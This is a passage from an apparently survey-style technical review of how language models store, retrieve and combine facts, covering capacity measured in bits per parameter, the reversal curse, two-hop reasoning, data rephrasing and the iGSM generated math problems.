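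Too much training is another possible explanation. Jiang and colleagues found that Set transferred best to C4 when the model had learned it moderately well, and that training it further raised the later loss on text. Yamaguchi and colleagues used at least 50 times as many Set tokens.

The damage also varied widely. On SmolLM3 data, for example, the average drop of 8.0 points had a standard deviation of 9.3 across checkpoints. A missing skill would probably cause a steadier deficit, so these runs may have suffered from unstable training. Repeating them with short inputs, loss computed only on the output, and several seeds would test these possibilities. If Set then helped, the retrieval account would lose its only example of a task that fails.

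## How many facts a model can store

Researchers measure how many facts fit into a given number of parameters by training models on biographies of invented people. They use biographies because a model can only memorise a fact such as a person's birthday, which follows no rule, unlike brackets and cellular automata, whose rules a model can learn and reuse.

### Facts, sentences and answers

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, as in (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). They measure knowledge in bits, so a fact counts for more if its value is harder to guess. A value drawn from D equally likely possibilities contains log₂ D bits, so a value with two possibilities contains 1 bit and a passport number contains far more.

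By this measure, a model has stored part of a fact if it gives the right value a higher probability than a uniform guess would. To reproduce a sentence, the model must also get the wording right, including words like "received mentorship and guidance" that contain no information about the person. A model can also store a fact without being able to answer questions about it. Models that saw only one fixed biography of each person stored almost as many bits as models that saw varied ones, but they could answer almost no questions. When the biographies varied, fine-tuning on questions about other people was enough for the model to answer questions about most of the facts it had stored.

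### The biography generator

Allen-Zhu and Li's generator picks each name from 160 million combinations and draws the person's attributes at random. It then chooses one of 50 sentence templates for each of six attributes and shuffles the sentences. This allows about 11 trillion versions of each biography, so the training data can include 1,000 biographies of the same person without repeating a text. Each appearance of a fact during training is one exposure, whether or not the wording is new.

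The version rewritten by Llama 2 has 40 biographies for each of up to a million people. A more abstract dataset replaces cities and employers with random strings, so researchers can vary the number of attributes and the length and range of their values.

The bits for one person follow from the number of possible values:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
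| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biography also names the city where the person works, but the employer determines it, so it adds nothing.

The model must also store each person's name, and picking one name out of 160 million takes about 27.3 bits. Because the order of the people doesn't matter, a million people take log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9, fewer bits each. That leaves 7.3 bits per name, which brings the total to 54.9 bits per person, or about 55 million bits for a million people. At 2 bits per parameter, this would fill a model of 27.5 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that recall was nearly perfect when the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, so a safer size would be 30.5 million.

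### From loss to stored bits

To find out how much a trained model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li add up its loss on the tokens of each name and value and ignore the other words. A uniform guess among 200 birth cities has a loss of 7.64 bits. If a model gives the right city a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit, so it gets credit for the other 6.64. With losses in bits, the total for N people is

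N × [(log₂ 160,000,000 − name loss) + (47.6 − value loss)].

Dividing this by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio. The name loss can't fall below log₂ N, because nothing indicates whose biography comes next.

They proved that, apart from small terms, this total is a lower bound on the information in the model's weights. The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose there are Q equally likely datasets and W possible settings of the weights. Any fixed setting gives the correct dataset an average probability of at most 1/Q. Choosing the setting after seeing the data can raise this average by at most a factor of W, to W/Q. A model that reproduces the data with high probability therefore needs a large W, and each bit of remaining loss reduces the number of bits the weights must hold by one.

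The argument works only for random data, because a designer could build one fixed dataset into the architecture. It also accounts only for stored names and values, although the weights may hold other information, such as the sentence templates.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on data about up to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures, the best capacity ratios were slightly above 2 for every dataset size, and no model exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best ratios were slightly above 1. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single layer did slightly worse. In the abstract dataset, the best ratio stayed at 2 or above as the number of possible values varied from 10 to 10,000.

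Other designs matched GPT-2 after long training but not after short training. The table gives approximate peak ratios, some of them calculated from the reported differences from GPT-2:

| Design | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama and Mistral | 2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2 without feed-forward layers | 2 | below 0.7 |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Llama and Mistral use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two intermediate results and are less stable in training. Replacing them with ordinary ones removed most of Llama's disadvantage. Models without feed-forward layers still stored facts, so attention layers can store them too.

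The last row shows a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward networks and sends each token to only a few of them. This model used 8.8% of its parameters on any given token, but its capacity after 1,000 exposures was only about a quarter lower than GPT-2's.

Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, so a model can use a quarter of the bits in its weights to store facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li used only one rounding method, applied after training, and suggest that models trained to use 4-bit weights might do better.

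### Junk data and marked sources

Most web pages contain few facts worth learning. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven-eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million other people, far too many for the model to learn. They still showed the model each useful biography 100 times, so training took eight times as long, but the capacity ratio for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

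More exposures reversed most of the decline. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the ratio was 3 times lower after 300 exposures and 1.3 times lower after 1,000. Highly repetitive junk, with biographies of only 1,000 people, did not lower the ratio.

An easier remedy was to put a special token in front of every useful biography, like adding "wikipedia.org" to text from Wikipedia. After 100 exposures, the ratio was then only 2 times lower than without junk, and after 300 it matched that junk-free result. The models learned what the token meant from the training data alone. However, the token separated useful facts from junk perfectly, which no domain name does.

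### Whether two bits is a law

In the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li call their finding a "precise, universal scaling law". They claim that the amount of factual knowledge a model can store grows in proportion to its parameters, and that the ratio is 2 bits per parameter. Their theorem implies neither claim, since for 16-bit weights it rules out only ratios above 16. The evidence is also more limited for larger models. For datasets of 2 million people or more, they trained one model per dataset to 1,000 exposures and chose its size so that the ratio would be close to 2. These runs show that larger models can reach 2 bits per parameter but give little evidence on whether they could exceed it.

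Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, appear to contradict the claim of proportionality. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts that were not written as sentences, gave each entity its own token, and looked for the narrowest model that recalled every fact. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically. They conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width, much faster than earlier studies had suggested.

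But width doesn't show how the table of token vectors grows. The table has one vector per entity and held 99% of the parameters in the largest experiment. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. A constant number of bits per parameter would also produce their logarithmic curve. With n entities, each new entity adds three facts of log₂ n bits each but only one vector to store them in, so the vector's length has to grow with log₂ n.

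They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the numbers of entities and relations. The required width rose from 6 with 9,216 entities and one relation to 45 with 96 entities and 96 relations. If these models also had one layer, the ratio changed only from about 2.2 to 1.8, even though most of the parameters moved from the token vectors to the rest of the network. This is good independent support for a figure near 2.

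Their results also show that measured capacity depends on training. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. Thorough tuning and up to 40,000 exposures removed this effect. A low measured ratio may therefore reflect poor training rather than a full model.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter is less certain than the proportional relationship between capacity and parameter count. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the capacity of another family of transformers for random labels also grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter.

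### Biographies mixed with web text

The number of facts a model can store does not always grow in proportion to its size when the facts are mixed with ordinary text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with educational web pages. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, keeping the share of biographies fixed as model size varied. Small models recalled almost none of the facts. Above a certain size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%, and this threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the data.

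Recall also rose sharply once biographies passed a threshold share of the training tokens. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the tokens and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the tokens, accuracy was still near zero for one model trained on each biography about 200 times and another trained on each about 3,000 times.

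Limited capacity can't explain this. A model with 70 million parameters failed to learn the 320,000 people at a share of 20%, but storing them would take fewer than 10 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, if their attributes had about as many possible values as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's data.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by how a model would divide limited capacity between the biographies and web text to minimize its overall loss. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the average loss by an amount that depends on how often each fact appears. The benefit of storing another bit about web text shrinks as the model grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. In a small model, every bit lowers the loss more if it is used for web text, so the best strategy is to ignore the biographies. Past the threshold, extra capacity goes to the biographies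 until the model has stored them all.

If the loss on web text falls as model size to the power −α, this account predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as size to the power −(α + 1). Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. In a separate experiment with common and rare biographies, they observed 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar trend in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact occurs.

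The account also suggests that a model can learn more facts if some are removed from its training data. If biographies keep the same share of the tokens but cover fewer people, each fact appears more often. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the full set from near zero to 40%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Adding short versions of real Wikipedia biographies, with little more than a name, birth date and occupation, increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

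These results are more consistent with the junk experiments than they appear. The biographies of 100 million people slowed learning, but a model had little to gain by storing them, so they didn't compete for space and more exposures could make up for this. Web text has patterns worth storing, so it keeps competing for space however long training lasts. However, Gu and colleagues counted only exact answers. A model could store several bits about a birth date and still get it wrong, so stored knowledge may rise more gradually than accuracy.

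### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens and obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They subtracted the model's loss from the total bits in the dataset, and increased the dataset size until the result stopped growing. Doubling the precision from 16-bit to 32-bit training raised the average across 16 model shapes only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

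Morris and colleagues measured a different quantity from the one in Part 3.3. Every token in a random string counts as information, whereas only names and values count in a biography, although the model also has to learn the templates and connect each name to the right values in any order. They also trained for much longer. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 sequences, and a dataset of that size would have appeared about 57,000 times in their training runs.

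Neither difference is a full explanation, because Basareh and colleagues used no sentences and up to 40,000 exposures and still found about 2.1. But they required the model to recall every fact, while Morris and colleagues counted partly memorised strings. A model may hold more bits in total if it can learn some data only partly. Random data can also give a low figure, such as the 0.78 for random labels. Training the same models on both random strings and biographies would help separate these effects.

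### Wikipedia and textbooks in 7 billion parameters

At 2 bits each, 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. This estimate assumes that the ratio holds in a model 14 times as large as any they trained for 1,000 exposures, which is plausible because it held over a 500-fold range.

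Their estimate of the knowledge in the texts is much weaker. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and at most 16 billion in textbooks, assuming 100,000 books of 160,000 words each, based mainly on the catalogues of three publishers. They believe these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits, or less than 0.68 bits per word, but give no calculation to support this. The sample biography in their paper has 54 words and 47.6 bits besides the name, or 0.88 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia would contain about 4 billion bits and fit easily, but the whole collection would contain 18 billion and would not fit. Overlap between textbooks would lower the total, and denser writing would raise it.

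Textbooks also contain proofs, explanations and methods, which don't reduce easily to names, attributes and values. Nobody has measured how many parameters a model needs to store this material. Real facts are less random than invented ones. A person's birthplace, for example, helps predict which university they attended, and a model could use such patterns to save space.

The ratio of 2 also requires about 1,000 exposures per fact. Famous facts appear that often on the web, but if the other facts appeared only once in the collection, a model would have to read 20.5 trillion words to see each of them 1,000 times. By comparison, Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens of all kinds. At 100 exposures per fact, the estimated capacity falls to 7 billion bits.

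Finally, the estimate assumes that the model has nothing else to store. A useful model also has to learn from web text, and Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia made up less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, a recent open model. Their results suggest that a model trained on such a mixture would fail to learn many rare facts even if it had room for them.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a far more pessimistic estimate. Lu and colleagues calculated in 2024 that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes over the data. But Basareh and colleagues point out that Lu's models kept improving up to about 1,000 passes, so longer training could considerably reduce the number of parameters needed.

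## When stored facts can be retrieved and used

A model has memorized a biography if it can reproduce the text, for example by continuing "Anya Briar Forger was born on" with the right date. Extraction is harder because the model has to answer "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" after seeing the date only in a biography. Manipulation means using the fact to work out something else, such as whether Anya was born in an even month, or who was born on October 2, 1996. Allen-Zhu and Li tested extraction in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* and manipulation in Part 3.2, using the invented biographies described in the previous section.

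### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained GPT-2 models on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models on six questions about each person in one half of the group and asked them the same questions about the other half.

Models that had read one fixed biography per person could predict its facts almost perfectly from the preceding text, but after fine-tuning they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came first after the name and had an accuracy of 33%. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

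Varying the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The architecture and training settings stayed the same, so the gains did not come from a larger model or longer training. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them.

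### The name or the preceding words

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li ran biographies through a model and trained probes to predict each attribute from the activations just before each fact. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2%, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the birth date, university and major. A question that gives only the person's name leaves out most of those cues.

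When each person had five varied biographies, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the first one appeared in the text, because the model had linked each fact to the person's name.

The variation has to separate the specific facts involved. In one dataset, the sentence giving the university always came before the one giving the major, although the pair could appear anywhere in the biography. The probe predicted the major much better once the university had appeared.

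A second kind of probe read the attributes from a text that contained only the person's name. Across the training sets, the probe's accuracy closely followed the accuracy on questions. This supports the explanation, but some agreement is expected because the probe and the fine-tuning both make small additions to a nearly frozen model so that it can map a name to an attribute.

### Questions and celebrities in pretraining

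Mixing questions into pretraining also made facts extractable. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on everyone's biographies together with questions about half the people. Even with one fixed biography per person, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

The models first learned the answers for people whose questions were in the training data, then those people's biographies, and only later how to answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test. Four-fifths of the entries in this mixture were questions, and accuracy fell when the share was lower. Only 2% of Llama's training tokens came from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, so ordinary pretraining may benefit much less.

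Varied biographies of some people also helped models retrieve facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the pretraining data, and fine-tuned only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The celebrity texts had to be similar in form to the other biographies. Replacing them with Wikipedia articles and books improved the model's English, but the model still struggled to extract facts from the biographies.

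### How recall develops during training

*How do language models learn facts?* offers a partial explanation of the celebrity effect. The researchers trained small transformers on varied biographies and measured the loss on each person's attributes throughout training, using wordings the models had not seen for that person.

The loss fell in three phases. The models quickly learned how common each value was, which gave them the lowest loss possible without knowing anything about individuals. The loss then stayed at this level for a long time before the models began to learn who had which attributes. This plateau lasted about 0.43 × N^0.81 steps, where N is the number of people, so ten times as many people made it about 6.5 times as long.

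During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns needed for recall. In the usual account of factual recall, an early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token, feed-forward layers retrieve facts about that person, and a late attention layer carries the requested fact to the position where the model predicts it. Until the last step works, errors in predicting a birthplace send only a weak training signal back to the name's tokens.

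To test this account, the researchers saved a model's attention patterns at several points in training and then trained new models with those patterns imposed. New models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps worked worse than those of an untrained model. Early in training, the model attended mainly to words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "is a native of", and too little to the name.

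Repeating some people more often shortened the plateau, because the model could develop recall on them and then apply it to everyone. But it also slowed the final phase, when the model learns the rarest people last. The best distribution was therefore more uneven when there were more people or less time to train. Starting with a small group, then switching to everyone, worked better than any fixed distribution the researchers tried. Celebrities may help in the same way. However, these experiments never repeated a biography word for word, so they don't fully explain the gain for people with only one biography.

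As soon as the models learned facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in it. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, but they no longer based their answers about them on how common each value was.

When the models were then fine-tuned on new people, they forgot many of the original facts within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new people. Including some of the old biographies reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop in recall. The models probably forgot because new associations overwrote old ones in the feed-forward layers. Their attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple feed-forward network without attention showed the same forgetting.

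### Using a fact without writing it down

For Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that had read varied biographies and could extract birth dates and majors almost perfectly. They fine-tuned these models on questions that require one further step. Some were about birth months, and others about an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 that they gave to each of the 100 majors. The table shows accuracy after training on questions about 50,000 people, when the model answers directly and when it first writes down the month or major:

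| Question | Simple guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person's birth month later than that person's? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's score modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is this person's major luckier than that person's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two majors' scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

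Practice in writing out facts before answering hardly improved direct answers. Models that had learned to write out the majors before comparing them scored 55.0% when they had to compare them directly.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can't efficiently perform even one step on a stored fact without first writing the fact down. Models can learn to sort the twelve months into odd and even without writing the month down, but very inefficiently, reaching only 76% accuracy after 10,000 examples. When they compared majors directly, their accuracy stayed close to guessing even after 2.5 million examples.

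A model could also fail to retrieve part of a fact directly. One that always gave the right birth date could be unable to give the year alone, because the year always followed the month and day in the biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It gave the correct birth dates for the celebrities in their test 99% of the time. When it had to identify directly which of two people was born first, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it was trained on fewer examples from the earlier period. Dates within a decade are also closer together, which could make the comparison harder.

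### Searching in reverse

Reverse search fails more completely. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models a person's attributes and asked for the name. Accuracy was near zero, even when they gave all six attributes, asked only for the first name and mixed such questions into pretraining. Birth date and birth city alone almost always identify one person, because there are 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so ambiguity can't explain the failure.

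The model has trouble identifying a person from their attributes because the biographies begin with the name. Training therefore teaches it to predict attributes from a name, but not a name from attributes. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, independently reported the same failure, in which a model that learns "A is B" does not learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test data, which paired invented names with invented descriptions. Some people appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first.

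The failure also appears in models trained on the web. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8%. It was better at giving the previous Bible verse when it could write out its steps. It recalled the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts on the web have numbers both before and after each verse.

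In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues propose training on every text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed copy. They report that this gives much better results on reversal tasks than standard training with the same amount of compute.

### Combining two stored facts

Some questions require two stored facts. A model that knows "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing "Michelle" first. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on facts about 2,000 invented entities, with 20 facts each. Their training data contained all the single facts and many two-hop facts, each of which combines two single facts. They left 5% of the single facts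 out of the two-hop training examples.

The models fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but their accuracy on new combinations of the other 95% of facts was then at most 9.2%. It was nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. On combinations of the facts set aside, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing activations and checking whether the answer changed. The lower layers look up Michelle, and the upper layers then look up her birth year. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training does not push the upper layers to store a fact that never comes second in a two-hop example.

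This account also explains the late improvement. With nine two-hop facts for every single fact, a model that memorizes everything has to store ten items per single fact, while the two-step method needs at most two. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually moves the model toward the two-step method because it stores less. The switch came sooner when the data contained more two-hop facts per single fact, regardless of the total amount of data.

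Comparisons generalized better. After long training, the models could compare two entities even if the facts about them had never appeared in a comparison. They looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough.

This result makes it unlikely that the failures in Part 3.2 reflect a limit of transformers in general. Wang and colleagues trained whole models on facts and comparisons together, continued long after the models had fitted the data, and used 20 possible values. Allen-Zhu and Li made small updates to models that had already been trained, and their majors had 100 possible scores. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results.

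In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that training models even longer let them use an isolated fact as the first step of a two-hop question, but never as the second. When the team removed some facts from the second position in all the training examples, the models failed on questions that needed them there, even if the facts had appeared in the first position. The team could also read the intermediate entity from the activations in 92% of cases before the models could answer new two-hop questions, so, as with the grammar probes, a model may contain information that it does not yet use.

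Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, made isolated facts usable in both positions of a two-hop question by changing only the training data. They added a copy of each individual fact with a placeholder token, which moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect. The method failed if only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, or if the training data contained no two-hop examples. The model apparently needed both kinds of facts in the same format to apply what it learned from one kind to the other.

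The main experiment used only 200 entities, and a placeholder at a fixed position has no obvious equivalent in ordinary text. Still, the experiment shows that the standard architecture can combine facts it has only seen separately. Sharing weights between layers might also help, because the second step can then use the same stored copy as the first. Wang and colleagues report that this improved their results on combinations of isolated facts.

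### Rephrasing real documents

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting important but rare texts during pretraining. A small model can do the rewriting, since it only has to change the wording and order. They warn that waiting until fine-tuning is often too late.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea on 265 real articles and short books. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 directly on these 1.3 million tokens was ineffective. Plain paraphrases helped, but more of them soon added little. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and concepts in each text and write about how pairs and triples of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

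Accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions rose steadily with each doubling of the synthetic text. With all of that text, the model's gain was 80% of what it would get from having the documents available when answering. The result supports the need for variation, but real documents seem to need more of it than biographies do. In a biography, each fact fits in one sentence, so new wordings and orders cover most of the ways to state it. Questions about a story may depend on connections between distant passages, and paraphrasing the story leaves those passages just as far apart.

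*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) also found that paraphrases and generated questions eventually stopped helping. Its method, in which a model devises different ways to study each document, kept improving accuracy up to 4 billion generated words. However, recall of particular facts fell as the researchers added more documents.

These studies also show that rephrasing can work after the original pretraining, which Llama 3 had already finished when Yang and colleagues began. Fine-tuning did not help in Part 3.1 because it contained only questions about other people, with no new versions of the test people's biographies. The variation has to be in the training that teaches the facts, whenever that happens. Adding facts later still risks overwriting old ones.

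### Variation already on the web

The web already supplies much of this variation for well-known facts, because many pages describe the same famous person in different words and with the facts in different orders. Allen-Zhu and Li give this as the reason models trained on web text can answer questions, when their own models failed after reading one fixed biography per person. The celebrity effect suggests that such pages also make facts about less famous people easier to extract, if the texts are similar in form.

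Rare facts are more of a problem. Yang and colleagues point out that specialist knowledge may appear only once or twice on the web, or only in private documents. The celebrity effect can't fully make up for this, because the people it helped had only one biography each, but the model trained on each biography hundreds of times. A model may never store a fact that appears only once on the web.

Training text varies the order in which it states a fact less often than it varies the wording. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because a few facts are very common and most are rare. A page about an obscure composer will usually give the name before the works, and there may be no other page that starts with one of the works. Paraphrasing the page in the same order would make its facts easier to extract from the composer's name, but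 would not help a model find the composer from a work.

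## How models solve generated grade-school mathematics

The models in Part 3.2 could rarely compare two stored facts without writing them down. A school maths problem states its facts in the prompt, so recall matters less, but solving it still takes several steps in the right order. Language models do very well on the standard test of such problems, but because they were trained on web text, their scores can't show whether they work out the answers or recall them from training.

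### What a GSM8K score can show

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). By mid-2024, the best models solved over 95% of the problems. But the problems are on the web, probably along with others that differ only in the numbers, so a model may have seen the solution, or at least the same pattern of steps.

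OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had included part of GSM8K's training set, but not its test set, in GPT-4's training data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports testing four open models for signs of memorized text and finding them in between 21% and 78% of GSM8K samples, depending on the model. No samples showed these signs in a version that kept the wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators. This contrast suggests memorization but doesn't prove it, because the unfamiliar arithmetic in that version's solutions could affect the test in other ways.

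*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested how much memorization inflates GSM8K scores by comparing them with scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave the original problems a higher probability, and leading models showed almost no drop.

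Neither result settles how a model solves the problems. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a drop could also mean the new problems are harder in some way, or that a model has adapted to the surface style of GSM8K. The new problems seem unlikely to be harder, because people solved slightly more of them than of the old ones in 15 minutes. If a leading model shows no drop, it may reason well, its developers may have filtered the data carefully, or it may have seen plenty of similar problems elsewhere.

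Researchers can't avoid the problem by training a model from scratch on GSM8K, because its 7,500 training examples are far too few. Having GPT-4 write variations would add text but probably few new solution patterns.

### How iGSM builds a problem

In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues used a generator called iGSM to produce as many problems as they needed. Training models only on these problems rules out contamination from the web. The calculations use only small whole numbers, and the problems require no common sense, such as knowing that a candle gets shorter as it burns, so the remaining difficulty is working out which quantities depend on which.

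The generator builds a problem in five steps:

1. **Categories.** It picks one of four hierarchies, such as ecosystems, creatures, organs and cells. It then chooses two to four neighbouring levels and two to four items for each level.
2. **Structure graph.** It links items on neighbouring levels. Each link is a quantity that the problem will state, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh. The links also imply totals that the problem never states, such as the number of organs of all kinds in each manatee.
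3. **Dependency graph.** It decides which quantities go into the calculation of which others. A stated quantity has up to four inputs, one of which may be a random number. The generator first builds the part that leads to the answer, then adds quantities that the answer doesn't depend on.
4. **Problem text.** It writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences, and puts the question before or after them.
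5. **Solution.** It writes one sentence for each quantity that the answer depends on, in an order that never uses a quantity before calculating it. Each calculation consists of operations on at most two numbers.

All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so no number exceeds 22. Each problem leaves its categories unexplained, so a model has to learn from many problems that, for example, an ileum is an organ.

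### A worked problem

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, print a short example, which asks how many organs a salt marsh has. These are its sentences in their shuffled order:

| Sentence | Necessary for the answer? |
|---|---|
| The number of each Manatee's Salivary Glands equals each Salt Marsh's Manatee. | Yes |
| The number of each Manatee's Ileum equals 18. | Yes |
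| The number of each Estuary's Walrus equals 2. | No |
| The number of each Salt Marsh's Manatee equals 3 more than each Manatee's Ileum. | Yes |

The first sentence is no use until the fourth has given the number of manatees, and the fourth depends on the second. The solution therefore starts with the ileum:

| Quantity | Letter | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manatee's Ileum | w | stated | 18 |
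| Salt Marsh's Manatee | A | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Manatee's Salivary Glands | Q | same as A | 21 |
| Manatee's Organs | m | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Salt Marsh's Organs | z | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The answer is 14. No sentence mentions the last two quantities. To find them, a model has to classify salivary glands and ilea as the manatee's organs, add up their counts, and multiply the total by the number of manatees. The walruses live in the estuary and don't affect the answer.

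A problem's difficulty depends mainly on its number of operations. Stating or copying a number counts as one operation, and so does each addition, subtraction or multiplication of two numbers. This example has five operations.

### Difficulty levels and templates

Ye and colleagues used two levels of difficulty:

| Level | Stated quantities | Operations in training | Operations in longer tests | Solution templates at the training limit |
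|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | up to 20 | up to 15 | 20 to 23 | at least 7 billion |
| Hard | up to 28 | up to 21 | 28 to 32 | at least 90 trillion |

For each training problem, the generator draws two random numbers of operations and uses the smaller one. Problems with few operations are therefore common, and only about one medium problem in 225 has the maximum of 15. An average over all training difficulties would hide failures on the hardest problems, so the researchers also tested problems with the maximum number of operations separately.

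Training and test problems never share a solution template. The researchers used the birthday paradox to estimate the number of possible templates. A random sample of n templates probably contains repeats unless there are at least roughly n² templates in total, so a large sample without repeats implies a much larger total.

### Accuracy on longer problems

The main model was GPT-2 small, with vectors of 768 numbers, modified to encode relative positions. It trained for up to 200,000 training steps, always on newly generated problems. Ye and colleagues used a program to check the model's trace, meaning the steps it writes before its answer. They counted a problem as solved only if the program found every step correct, so guessing the final number was not enough.

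The table shows the share of medium problems solved by this standard, along with the results when Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training:

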